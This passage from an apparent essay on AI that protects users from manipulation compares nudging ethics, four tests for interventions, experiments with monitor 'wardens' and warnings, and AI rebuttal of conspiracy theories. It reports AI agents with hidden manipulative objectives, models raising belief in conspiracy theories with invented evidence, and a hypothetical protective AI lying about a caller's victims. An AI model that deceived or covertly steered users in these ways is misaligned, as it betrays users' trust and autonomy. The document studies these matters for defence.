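The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed nudges as a way to help people choose better. For example, an employer can enrol staff in a pension plan and let them opt out, which raises enrolment because people tend to stay with a default. In *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, Koralus (2025) recounts Sunstein's main defence, which is that nudges are inevitable. Every form has some default and every choice some wording, so objecting to nudges in general is pointless. The same defence could apply to a protective AI, since it has to put some message at the top of the inbox and mention some fact first.

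A protective AI has to put some message first, but it does not follow that it may choose the order for its effect on what the user believes. It could sort messages by date instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case, in which a man is on his way to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that passengers cannot help bumping into each other. He deliberately bumps a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but this does not excuse him.

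Koralus also questions how much framing influences people. He notes that researchers have worked hard to find framing effects of any size, that experience weakens some of them, and that one analysis found no evidence that nudging works after correcting for publication bias. If he is right, many choices can be worded in several ways with much the same result, and a protective AI will often have a neutral wording available.

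The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objects to nudging on grounds of dignity. In a passage Sunstein quotes, Waldron asks what becomes of our self-respect when so many of our choices "are manipulated to promote what someone else sees" as our interest. Sunstein considers the worry legitimate in other contexts but exaggerated for nudges, because he does not regard most of them as manipulative.

Koralus argues that if AI systems nudge very large numbers of people towards whatever their designers presume to be good, people will lose the chance to learn by reaching different conclusions and comparing them. He would rather have AI systems ask questions, as Socrates did. In case B, the AI might ask the user what they would expect to see if the movement were not what it claims to be. Questions can be loaded too, but the user at least has to supply the answer.

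### Four tests for an intervention

Four practical tests follow from these accounts. They concern disclosure, reasons, the power to overrule, and whose aims the intervention serves.

A protective AI can begin by asking whether the user would have good grounds to feel betrayed if they later learned what it did and why it chose that method over a plainer one. Sunstein thinks that a justified sense of betrayal afterwards is often the mark of manipulation. This test is useful even if the AI doesn't explain everything at the time. But disclosure cannot be the only test. Sunstein notes that if a cinema announced that its previews contained subliminal advertisements, the audience could still object. The father's guilt trip would also pass a disclosure test, since he hid nothing.

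A guilt trip fails the reasons test, which is whether an intervention shows the user why they should act or merely gets them to act. The AI can apply the test by asking whether it would still have used the method if the method revealed nothing to the user. Developers can also check by asking users afterwards to explain why they hung up. A user who can say only that the AI sounded alarmed was given no reason, or at best a reason to trust the AI.

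The user's ability to overrule the AI matters mainly for paternalism, and a "continue anyway" button may not be enough to provide it. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, argue that people who rely on AI advice often have no sign of when it is failing, so they cannot judge when to override it. They also warn that reliance can weaken the skills needed to make that judgment. In one study they describe, students gave better feedback on each other's work with prompts from an AI, and did significantly worse once the prompts stopped. A user whose AI has handled every suspicious call for five years may similarly struggle to judge one without it. To make the power to overrule useful, the AI has to tell the user how sure it is and what would show that it is wrong.

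Finally, the intervention should serve the user's aims rather than the protector's. A company that sells protection profits when its customers feel unsafe, and a bank that supplies a protective AI may mostly want fewer refund claims. Even an AI with no commercial owner can end up pursuing whatever its training rewarded, such as a high number of blocked frauds. The AI also has to know what the user's aims are. Sunstein groups uninformed manipulators with malign ones when he sorts manipulators by motive.

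| Intervention | Survives disclosure? | Gives reasons? | Can the user overrule it? | Serves the user's aims? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: explain the trick and suggest ringing the number on the bank card | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Case A: claim, falsely, that this caller has robbed 300 people today | No | No | Yes | Yes, if the caller is a fraudster |
| Case A: openly block the transfer, with no way round | Yes | Yes, if the AI explains | No | Yes, if the caller is a fraudster |
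| Case B: tell the user who funds the movement | Yes | Yes, if the facts are accurate and relevant | Yes | Disputed |
| Case B: quietly place old friends' messages above the new friend's | Probably not with the user in September | No | Not while the user is unaware of it | Disputed |

In case A, explaining the trick and suggesting a call to the bank passes every test, so the AI has little excuse for starting with anything else. The invented claim might work faster. Its defenders could cite Sunstein, who suggests that a government may perhaps meet "fire with fire" in answering decades of manipulative tobacco advertising, though he adds that some people would reply that two wrongs do not make a right. A more practical objection is that the caller has already frightened the user into acting without thinking. Frightening them further may get them off the phone, but it also prolongs the state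 that made them easy to rob, and the fraudster can call again.

The recording of the pensioner is harder to judge. It passes the disclosure test if the AI would be willing to tell the user why it chose that recording, and it passes the reasons test if the pensioner explains how the fraud worked. A tearful clip with the explanation cut out would fail the reasons test, even though every word in it was true.

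The tests settle less in case B. The user in January might be grateful to learn that the AI had been moving old friends' messages to the top, while the user in September would probably be furious. The disclosure test therefore depends on which version of the user should be the judge, as does the test of the user's aims. The tests of reasons and overruling depend much less on that question. They allow the AI to report who funds the movement, point out that the friend has been discouraging contact with other people, and ask questions, provided the user can tell it to stop. The AI could still slant its case by reporting only what counts against the movement, so to pass the reasons test honestly, it would also have to mention what counts in the movement's favour.

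### What developers tell their models

AI developers have written some of these tests into the rules for their general-purpose models. In its January 2026 constitution for its model Claude, Anthropic tells Claude not to exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's rational agency, and to appeal to emotions only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. The constitution also includes a form of the disclosure test: if Claude would not be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. When a person wants help with something legal that endangers only themselves, Anthropic wants Claude to weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally to favour autonomy.

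The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec forbid the assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, including through psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts or selective emphasis. The assistant may push back when a request seems to conflict with the user's long-term goals, but it should respect the user's final decision.

Anthropic's rules clearly exclude the invented claim about 300 victims, and so do OpenAI's honesty requirements. The recording is a harder case. It is accurate and relevant, as Anthropic requires, but that requirement does not settle whether Claude may search a hundred such recordings for the one that will frighten this user most. OpenAI bans steering the user in pursuit of the assistant's own agenda, and it is debatable whether protecting the user from a fraudster counts as one. Case B exposes a deeper gap. Both companies tell their models to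 respect the user's decision, which is good guidance when the decision is the user's own. But a protective AI has to act when it suspects that someone else has shaped the decision, and the user will sincerely deny this if asked.

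## Warnings and private advice during a conversation

The targets of manipulation often believe they are getting help. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people made financial or emotional decisions with an AI agent, which had a hidden objective in two of the three conditions. Of those who made financial decisions with the simpler of the two manipulative agents, 86.8% called it helpful, and 13.2% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. A protective AI therefore can't wait for its user to ask for help. The mildest active step is to watch the conversation and tell only the user what it suspects.

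### How a second AI watches a conversation

The warden that Wachowiak and colleagues tested is an off-the-shelf language model with about a page of instructions. On each turn, the assistant sends the user a message. The warden then reads the conversation so far, without seeing the assistant's private reasoning, and either writes the user a short note or stays silent. The user then replies to the assistant, which never sees the note.

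Under its instructions, the warden should write a note when it sees false urgency, posing as an authority, appeals to guilt, suspicious claims, pressure that grows when the user resists, attempts to get round established procedures, or signs that the user is "being swayed inappropriately". It should stay silent if the request is routine, the user is coping, the warden has nothing new to add, or its suspicion is speculative. Each note rates the risk as medium or high, explains the concern in two or three sentences and suggests one concrete action. In one conversation about building a website, for example, the warden pointed out that the coding assistant was asking for access to all of the user's personal files, which the project did not need.

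A warden listening to the phone call in case A would have clear warning signs, because the caller claims authority and insists on speed, and ringing the bank is an obvious step. It would have much less evidence about the friend in case B. To decide whether the friend is swaying the user inappropriately, the warden would need a view on which changes of mind are appropriate, which is the question in dispute.

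Poonsiriwong and colleagues built a monitor that gives less advice. After each exchange, a classifier checks for five kinds of manipulation: flattery, favouring a brand, claiming human feelings or memories, slipping in a topic the user never raised, and encouraging something harmful. If it finds one, a cartoon dog beside the chat barks, names the suspected kind and asks the user a question about what they have just read, without giving a verdict or recommending anything.

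The interface that Smith and colleagues tested interrupts the user only once, after the chatbot's third reply. After that, it puts small tags under suspect replies, which the user can open for an explanation, and keeps a running summary of the tactics and hidden incentives so far. Such a summary could help in case B, where each message looks harmless on its own. But the AI would need access to months of private messages, which makes outside audits and processing on the user's device more important.

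### What the three experiments found

| | Wachowiak and colleagues | Poonsiriwong and colleagues | Smith and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 120 | 150, in five groups | 488, in two groups |
| Task | Four decisions, two with an honest assistant and two with a manipulative one | Planning a trip and researching a presentation with a chatbot that had ten scripted manipulative turns | Seeking advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective |
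| Basis for the warnings | A language model's reading of the conversation | A language model's reading of each exchange | The manipulative chatbot's own plan |
| Main result | Manipulator's success fell from 65.4% to 30.4% | Compliance with steered recommendations fell from 71.7% to 53.7% | Belief shift towards the chatbot's objective fell from 15.3 to 3.3 points out of 100 |
| Effect on honest conversations | Appropriate decisions fell by 8.6 percentage points | Outside the compliance measure | Not measured |

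The warden was a weaker model than the manipulative assistant, but it cut the assistant's success rate by 45 percentage points when users chose an investment, 39 when they decided on file access and 38 when they picked a business strategy to pitch. In the hiring task, the rate fell by only 19 points, which was not statistically significant.

Hiring was also one of the two tasks where false alarms did the most damage. The warden too often mistook an ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for steering. In one case, it objected when an honest assistant raised doubts about a candidate the user had just said they preferred, which a manipulator might do but any good colleague would do too.

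The investment task shows the problem more clearly. Participants had to maximise their returns, and a fund called Anchor had the best expected value. When a dishonest broker pushed a different fund, the warden told the user to stick to their calculations and choose Anchor. But when an honest broker recommended Anchor, the warden sometimes described that as steering too. It seems to have reacted to persistence and leading questions more than to whether the advice was right. The warnings also strengthened some users' existing inclination to avoid the worst possible outcome.

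Not every false alarm did harm. In the file-access task, users who became wary of an honest assistant typically offered it a narrower alternative, such as uploading the specific file it needed. In the business task, users with an honest assistant chose the better strategy more often when they had a warden. The average cost of 8.6 points therefore combines real losses with some sensible caution and even some gains. (Whether that cost is worth paying depends on how often users meet manipulators.)

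Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations across 14 scenarios, with language models playing the users. Wardens reduced the manipulators' success rate from 34.7% to 12.3%, but they also reduced honest assistants' success rate by 14.8 percentage points. Manipulators succeeded 13.5% of the time when the warden was no more capable than the simulated user it was protecting, and 10.8% of the time when it was as capable as the manipulator. So a protective AI may be useful even when it is less capable than the manipulator, which is encouraging for people who cannot afford the best model.

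That result warrants caution because simulated users followed the warden's advice much more closely than real people did. The manipulators' standard instructions also did not mention a warden, so the manipulators had no particular reason to look for messages that would get past one.

The dog's clearest success came when users chose between two real hotels. The chatbot described one far more warmly, although it cost more and had lower ratings. Half of the users without protection chose that hotel, compared with 13% of those who got plain warnings they could dismiss.

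For most of the other choices, resisting was less obviously better. In eight of the ten steered decisions, complying meant accepting a suggestion from the chatbot. On the flattery turns, for example, the chatbot complimented the user and then made a suggestion that may have been good. A user who rejected it because of a warning about the compliment did not necessarily benefit. Participants also made choices on turns without scripted manipulation. Those choices could show whether the warnings also put people off honest suggestions, but the compliance rate covers only the steered choices.

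Two of the groups received a briefing on manipulative tactics before they started, and one of these also wrote an example of a manipulative message. They followed 60.0% and 59.3% of the steered recommendations, not significantly less than the group without protection. People who had to type a reply to each warning did not follow significantly fewer either, but the groups were so small that the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that composing a reply may have used up the attention people needed to scrutinise the chatbot, though they did not test this.

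Smith and colleagues report a 78% reduction, the largest of the three effects, but their explanations relied on information no real protective AI would have. Before each reply, the manipulative chatbot wrote down the tactic and hidden incentive it was going to use, and the interface showed users that plan. The researchers did this to test the explanations separately from the accuracy of a detector. When they had a language model identify the tactics from the text alone, it hardly agreed with human annotators, scoring between 0.01 and 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two human annotators scored only 0.35 to 0.49 with each other. The 78% is therefore best read as an estimate of what explanations can do when they are correct.

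The experiment also did not show how wrong explanations affect people, because both groups talked to the same manipulative chatbot. An equally confident explanation of a tactic that nobody had used might turn people against good advice just as effectively.

### How warned users pushed back

Smith and colleagues classified all 1,927 messages that the 238 users who received explanations sent to the chatbot. Users carried on without resistance in 40.5% of the messages. In 28.4%, they argued with the substance of the advice, for instance by pointing out that it did not fit their circumstances. In 24.0%, they tried to change how the chatbot was responding, for instance by refusing a request or asking for other options. They challenged the chatbot about its motives in only 4.6%, even though the interface had just shown them what those motives were.

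People who more often continued without resisting moved further towards the chatbot's objective (a correlation of 0.28). This does not show that arguing back protected anyone, since people who were hard to persuade may have argued more. Still, Smith and colleagues think interfaces could help users ask for evidence or opposing arguments, which would give those who don't know what to do next somewhere to start.

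They also worry that a warning system could become a "protective honeypot" that keeps people talking to a manipulator because they feel safe. This is a serious risk in case A, because a user who stays on the line to argue with the fraudster, reassured that the AI is listening, is in more danger than one who hangs up.

### Recognising manipulation and resisting it

Recognising manipulation does not necessarily lead people to resist it, according to *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). In the study, 2,012 people chose an e-book from a large catalogue, a random fifth of which was sponsored. When a chatbot actively promoted the sponsored books without disclosing the sponsorship, 61.2% of people chose one. The researchers warned another group beforehand that the chatbot would promote some books, and labelled each of these books "Sponsored".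 This roughly doubled people's accuracy at identifying the promoted books, from 17.9% to 35.1%, but 55.5% still chose one, and the difference from 61.2% was not statistically significant.

Some of these people may have made an informed choice. The sponsored books were no worse than the others on average, and a reader can see a label and still want the book. But when the researchers later explained the experiment and again offered everyone a dollar in exchange for their book, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points, as much in the group with labels as in the other groups that had faced active promotion. If the labels had fully informed people, fewer of those who saw them should have changed their minds after the explanation.

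*Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026), a field study, found a similar gap in everyday use. In the study, 45 frequent chatbot users installed a browser extension that checked replies for problems such as overconfidence, invented facts and flattery. After a week with visible warnings, 44 of the 45 agreed that the extension had made them more aware of potential harms. Yet participants questioned or challenged 10.8% of the flagged replies that week, compared with 8.7% the week before, when the extension flagged replies without telling them, and this difference was not statistically significant either.

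In the barking-dog experiment, by contrast, people who got plain warnings resisted more manipulation but did not recognise more of it. Everyone could click a flag on any message they found manipulative, but 80% never flagged a scripted manipulative turn, and the median number flagged was zero in all five groups. How often people flagged a tactic was also a poor guide to how often they resisted it. They flagged the chatbot's claims to human feelings or memories more than any other tactic (14.0% of the time), but still went along with 73.3% of the suggestions that accompanied those claims.

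Explanations may close the gap. In the study by Smith and colleagues, users who received explanations resisted more and rated the chatbot's advice as more biased (5.55 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.30 without explanations). But these users had been told the truth about a chatbot that was manipulating them, in more detail than any other group.

### Informed or merely steered

A warning that makes people resist without making them more aware of manipulation may have steered them in the opposite direction rather than informed them.

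The argument that the warden steered users is that they may have learned to avoid whatever it warned about. This would protect them as long as the warnings were right, but it would give them no reason of their own to refuse, so the warnings would fail the reasons test. The false alarms support this reading. When the warden wrongly cast suspicion on an honest broker, some users moved away from the best fund. Participants rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5 after only a few conversations, and during the false alarms that trust was misplaced. The warden also sometimes told people which option to choose, rather than just describing tactics.

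On the other reading, the measures of awareness missed what users had learned. To show recognition, participants had to click a small flag while busy planning a trip, or later rate how present "dark patterns" had been over the whole session. Someone could respond to the dog's question by looking up the two hotels, see that one was cheaper and better rated, and book it without thinking about the chatbot's motives. That person has chosen for a good reason. Autonomy requires people to have reasons for their choices, and they can have those without working out the motives of whoever is trying to persuade them.

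The hotel result favours this second reading, because the warnings had a large effect where users could easily check the facts. In simulations by Wachowiak and colleagues, the manipulators' success rate was also 23 percentage points lower with full explanations than with bare notices of risk, although language models played the users.

An experiment could separate the two readings by deliberately giving people some false warnings, but none of the three experiments did this. Informed users should discard many of the false warnings after checking them, while users who merely react to an alarm should obey true and false warnings alike. The warden did move users much further against manipulators than against honest assistants. This is weak evidence of how well users can tell a good warning from a bad one, because the warden may have raised fewer or milder alarms about honest assistants, as it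 did in the simulations.

Until someone runs that experiment, the safest warning gives the user something to check. In case A, the user can settle the question by ringing the bank, and a false alarm wastes a few minutes. In case B, the user has no similar way to check a general warning that the friend is manipulative, and would have to take the AI's word against the friend's.

### Warning fatigue

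All three experiments tested warnings that were new to the participants. People tend to pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it, which psychologists call habituation. False alarms make this worse, because people respond less to an alarm that has repeatedly been wrong (the "cry-wolf effect"). *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) reports behavioural signs of habituation in AI code review, where reviewers also have to keep scrutinising a long stream of mostly acceptable material.

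A protective AI could produce many warnings. The extension tested by Elangovan and colleagues flagged 43.9% of chatbot replies in the week when users could see the flags, mostly for minor problems. Users rated about two-thirds of the warnings they assessed as helpful, but 13 of the 45 users complained of false, irrelevant, overcautious or inconsistent warnings, and 13 found the warnings excessive, repetitive or distracting. One week was too short to show whether people would eventually stop reading them.

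People in the group with plain warnings got about 13 alerts over 28 replies, and roughly four of those came on turns where the script called for no manipulation. Most of those four must have been false alarms, since human coders found manipulation in only 2% of such turns. After a year of warnings like these, a user might well ignore one about a real fraudster.

Designers have some remedies. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite evidence that varying a warning's appearance slows habituation, and that people are less likely to disregard warnings that arrive at a natural pause. Smith and colleagues limited their interface to one compulsory interruption after people in an early trial said repeated warnings could be a burden. The AI could also stay silent unless the stakes are high. This suits case A, where one mistake can cost the user their savings, but it would silence the AI through most of case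 B, where no single message seems to justify an interruption.

Users may take the absence of a warning as reassurance. Some users took the extension's "No issues detected" notice as a sign that a reply was accurate, and one said it "makes me trust the information more". Participants also reported seeking alternative viewpoints less often in the week with visible warnings, perhaps because they felt the extension was doing the checking for them. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) describes the same "implied truth effect" in research on misinformation, where labelling false stories makes people trust unlabelled ones more because they assume somebody has checked them. In case B, if a protective AI stays silent for months while the friend is patient, the user may take its silence as a sign that the friend can be trusted.

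### Suspicion of honest speakers

A warning can also make people doubt things that are true. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (2024), Hoes, Aitken and colleagues tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. These measures reduced false beliefs but also made people more sceptical, including of accurate information.

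Research on eyewitness memory has found a related problem, the "tainted truth effect". *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event* describes experiments in which people who were warned about a source then rejected some details it had reported correctly. If this carries over to conversations, a user who learns that the friend in case B lied about the movement's funding may also stop believing the friend's true and useful remarks, including fair criticisms of the user's older friends.

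The wording of a warning seems to matter. In one experiment in *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results*, a banner questioning the reputation of sources lowered people's average trust rating for accurate search results from 2.72 to 2.47. A milder banner that Google uses, which says only that results are changing quickly, had no such effect.

Doubt about one message does not always change people's wider attitudes. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested labels that identified an article about a policy as AI-generated. The labels made people think the article was less accurate and reduced their interest in the policy, but did not significantly change their support for it or their general concern about misinformation. The experiments on protective AI provide only tentative evidence about whether suspicion spreads to AI assistants in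 general. After all participants had learned that their chatbot was manipulative, belief that AI assistants have their users' interests at heart had fallen further among those who had seen the explanations by Smith and colleagues than among those who hadn't.

Nobody has yet measured whether a year of warnings about strangers makes people more suspicious of their families. A protective AI can reduce this risk by naming the doubtful claim and saying what would settle it, instead of casting doubt on the person who made it. This also gives a manipulator less to exploit. False labels can damage the credibility of authentic content, so a manipulator who learned how to trigger warnings could use them to discredit a daughter who is telling the user to hang up.

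## Arguing back and preparing the user in advance

A warning leaves the user to deal with the doubtful claim. A protective AI can go further and try to change what the user thinks, either by arguing against the manipulator or by teaching the user about a tactic before they meet it. Most of the evidence on arguing comes from experiments on conspiracy theories. These are a demanding test because many psychologists thought that facts did little to change believers' minds.

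### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo condensed each answer into a single statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Some then discussed the theory with the model, which had been given their reasons and instructed to change their minds, while a control group discussed a neutral topic with it. After three rounds, which took about eight minutes, the first group's belief in the theory had fallen by about 20%, and it had not significantly recovered ten days or two months later. Belief also fell, though by less, among people who called the theory extremely important to their worldview.

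The journal *Science* later issued an expression of concern about the article because the researchers had found errors in their public dataset and in how they screened participants. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues released corrected data on 2,044 believers, which still show the 20% drop and its persistence. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

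If the method worked through charm or the sheer number of words, an AI that used it would be hard to tell apart from a manipulator. Costello, Pennycook and Rand therefore changed one feature of the conversation at a time in *Just the Facts* (2026).

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Standard dialogue | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
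| AI told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Exchange presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Only the last version was clearly weaker. Without evidence, the AI relied on stories, analogies and appeals to empathy, which had little effect. In a second experiment, a single tailored message had an estimated 79% of the effect of a full dialogue. Participants who had changed their minds mostly credited facts and logic that addressed their own reasons, and far fewer mentioned trusting the AI.

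These results suggest that a protective AI can argue respectfully without becoming much less persuasive. It can announce that it is taking a side, drop the friendliness, keep its case short and then leave the user alone. However, the comparisons were fairly coarse. The first experiment could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points, so it may have missed a small loss of persuasiveness from announcing the aim.

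The method depends on having evidence to cite, and there is often little. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested it within days of the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk. In each case, belief fell by about 7 points more than in a control group, a smaller effect than for older theories. Almost nothing was known about Trump's attacker, so the AI relied less on rebuttal and more on asking open questions and stressing how much was still uncertain. People's belief in a plot declined, but their trust in the official explanation did not significantly increase. A protective AI will often face a similar lack of evidence, since no one has compiled rebuttals for a small movement or a private friendship.

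The same method also spreads false beliefs, as the earlier experiments on promoting conspiracies showed with GPT-4o. Costello and colleagues repeated the test with four newer models that had permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro raised belief in the theories by 23, 21 and 16 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theories despite its instructions, and lowered belief by 14 points. Since AI models can be this persuasive about false theories, a user who finds a protective AI convincing has learned little about whether it is right.

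### Beliefs the user cannot defend

If the protective AI wins the argument, the user now holds a true belief and can name a fact that supports it, but may have no answer for the next person who disputes it. The standard dialogue in *Just the Facts* contained about 26 factual claims, more than most people could check or remember. In the experiments on promoting conspiracies, a second AI's correction reversed the first AI's effect. People responded to evidence both times, but each time the AI chose which evidence they saw.

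Participants went back to their usual sources for two months and did not drift back to their old beliefs, which counts somewhat against this worry. But those sources presumably did not tailor their replies to each participant the way an AI manipulator would.

Regular help may also make people worse at judging for themselves. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), participants were 21 percentage points more accurate at judging content while an AI helped them. But by the fourth week, their unaided accuracy on new items immediately after using the AI had dropped by 15.3 points, mainly because they missed more fakes. Their unaided accuracy before each session did not change significantly, so they may have become less careful after using the AI rather than lost a skill. Still, four weeks of successful corrections had not made them better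 at judging content on their own.

People get much of their ordinary knowledge from others in this way. Few could defend their belief that antibiotics don't cure colds against a well-read sceptic, and relying on a doctor does not make them less autonomous. In case A, the user needs to know that the caller is not from the bank, and it hardly matters whether they could defend that belief in a debate. Being able to defend the belief matters more in case B, where it concerns how to live. A user who leaves the movement only because the AI argued better than the friend is now relying on the AI's persuasion instead of the friend's.

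People may already distinguish between being convinced of a belief and being ready to answer for it. In the experiment with the four newer models, participants also wrote social media posts about their theory and said how likely they would be to share them. When the AI argued for the theory, the share of people willing to post in its favour rose by 9 points at most, even with the models that raised belief by 20 points or more. When the AI argued against it, that share fell by 24 points. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they tell others. A protective AI could therefore ask the user to explain any new conviction, including one that came from the AI, to someone they trust before acting on it.

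### Preparing the user for a tactic

Preparation aims to give the user a skill instead of a conclusion. The psychologist William McGuire developed "inoculation theory" in 1961 by analogy with vaccination. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) explains the theory's idea that meeting weakened arguments helps people build defences against stronger ones. Researchers now apply this to misinformation and call it "prebunking". They warn people that someone may try to mislead them, show them a mild example of a tactic such as scapegoating, and often let them practise spotting it. In one field experiment, researchers showed 90-second videos of this kind to about 5.4 million YouTube users.

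Prebunking could help people tell true stories from false ones, or it could just make them doubt everything. Signal detection theory separates the two effects. Let H be the share of false stories a person calls false, and F the share of true stories they call false. Their ability to tell the two apart is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where z converts a share into a position on the bell curve.

For example, someone with H = 60% and F = 30% has a d′ of about 0.8. If training raises H to 75% and F stays at 30%, d′ rises to 1.2, and the person has become better at distinguishing lies from truth. If F also rises, to 46%, d′ is still about 0.8, and the person catches more lies only because they believe less of everything.

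*A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. It found that both games and videos consistently improved discrimination and, according to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, did so without creating general distrust.

That analysis is one side's contribution to a dispute that Stafford describes in *Helping people spot misinformation*. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham had earlier found that two popular inoculation games made players call more stories false, including true ones, without improving their ability to tell true from false. A second study reached the same conclusion from new data. The 33 experiments come from inoculation's proponents. They are the larger body of evidence and probably deserve more weight, but a similar analysis of independent experiments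 would be more convincing.

Getting better at spotting a manipulation tactic may not help people judge what is true. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe five studies with 7,286 participants in which training against emotional manipulation made people better at identifying it. They got better at telling true from false only when the training came with a prompt to think about accuracy. This makes sense because true messages can be emotional too. A genuine fraud alert from a bank is alarming, and a user who has learned only that manipulators use fear might ignore it.

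Better briefings may sharpen users' judgement without making them cynical. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) reports this result after comparing several briefings, including an accuracy prompt and lessons on misleading strategies with three practice claims. But the effects of preparation fade. Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer* summarises five experiments with 11,759 people in which reminders extended the benefit, so a protective AI would have to repeat its lessons.

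Most of this research used headlines, posts and videos, and the evidence from conversations is mixed. The briefings that Poonsiriwong and colleagues gave before a chat did not significantly reduce compliance, but *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning before a conversation helped people resist a model that was trying to change their views. Resistance alone is not the right goal, though. Participants in *Just the Facts* who knew that the AI was trying to persuade them still changed their views about as much as the others, and since the AI had good evidence, they were probably right to.

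Preparation also affects how users judge people they haven't heard from yet. Warning users about a tactic does little harm if honest people rarely use it. In case A, the AI can warn the user that real banks don't ask customers to move money to a "safe" account, and this will lead the user to distrust hardly any honest callers. The tactics in case B look much more like friendship. If the AI teaches the user in January to beware of attentive new acquaintances who remember birthdays and criticise old friends, the user may come to suspect many people who are just kind, and some whose criticism is fair.

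The friend in case B also prepares the user in advance. The friend suggests that the user's older friends don't really understand them, which gives the user a reason to discount whatever those friends later say about the movement. An AI that briefed the user against the movement before they had heard from it would be doing much the same. Preparation is easier to defend when it tells the user what to check and what would clear the speaker of suspicion. For instance, the AI might suggest asking any new group where its money comes from and how it treats people who leave, since an honest group can answer both questions well.

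### Rebuttal, both sides or questions

A protective AI that decides to discuss the movement has at least three ways to do it.

| Method | What the AI does | What it asks of the user | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided rebuttal | Makes the case against a claim | To follow the case and decide whether to trust it | The user replaces one authority with another |
| Two-sided presentation | Makes the best case for the claim and the best case against it | To weigh the two, which takes time and some background knowledge | The AI writes both cases and can make one of them weak |
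| Questions | Asks what the claim rests on and what would count against it | To find the answers | The user lacks the facts, or loses patience |

Rebuttal suits factual claims, especially urgent ones. A user on the phone with a fraudster, for example, doesn't need to hear the best case for transferring the money. All the conspiracy experiments used one-sided rebuttal, so they provide little evidence about how the other methods compare with it.

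Presenting both sides guards against slanting a case by using true facts selectively. But it is hard to make a good case for a view while trying to refute it, and the user may not notice if the AI does it badly. In case B, the AI can easily address this by suggesting that the user put the AI's strongest objection to the friend and hear the reply.

Questions leave most of the reasoning to the user. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI feedback phrased as questions helped people identify logically flawed statements more accurately than direct explanations did. In another study it describes, second-language students whose AI assistant only asked questions improved more than students with ordinary feedback at using evidence and dealing with counterarguments, but not at taking a stance. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) reports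 that users of "thinking assistants", which guide people with questions, reflected more on their own thinking than users of AI agents that focus on giving answers.

The students' results suggest that questions in case B might make the user better at supporting and testing their reasons for joining. The user might still join, and on this view of protection that counts as a success, although the user's family may disagree. But a user who reasons carefully from a lie about the movement's funding will still reach the wrong conclusion, so the AI should correct the lie directly.

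### Metaphilosophical paternalism

Wei Dai has proposed a more ambitious kind of help, which he calls "metaphilosophical paternalism". Metaphilosophy studies what philosophy is and what counts as doing it well. Dai suggests AI could use a true theory of good reasoning to support people's philosophical reasoning and correct their errors, which would protect them from manipulative ideas and from their own mistakes. He thinks finding such a theory could take a long time, and wants to pause AI development until people have found it, presumably for decades.

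This approach is attractive because the AI would judge how someone reasons instead of what they conclude. In case B, it might point out that the friend's argument assumes its conclusion, or that the user accepts a kind of evidence from the movement that they would reject from anyone else. It would have to apply the same standards to the user's older friends and to itself. If it did, a user could in principle pass every check and remain in the movement.

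One objection is that people may judge a theory of reasoning by whether it threatens their existing beliefs. If so, the only way to persuade them might be to use tactics that would work equally well for a false theory. The user in September could well react this way. A religious movement may teach that revelation or obedience to a teacher is a better guide than argument, and an AI that treats this as an error has taken a side against the movement, even if it never mentions the movement's doctrines.

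Another objection is that there may be no good theory to find. Dai accepts this possibility but would find it very strange, because it would mean that people have no agreed way to tell good arguments from bad on many philosophical questions, even with unlimited time to think. He hopes a good theory might become about as uncontroversial as the standards of mathematical proof. If some people still rejected it, the theory might help settle how to treat them. He leaves open the possibility that this could include imposing policies on them or using persuasion that would also work for false views. Either would be hard to reconcile with respect for their autonomy unless they had agreed to it.

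Until somebody has such a theory, a protective AI can apply only standards that the user already accepts. Most people, including most members of movements, agree that an argument should not contradict itself or misquote its sources. These standards are much less than Dai wants, but they cover a good deal of what a manipulative friend might do.

### An honest protector that is wrong

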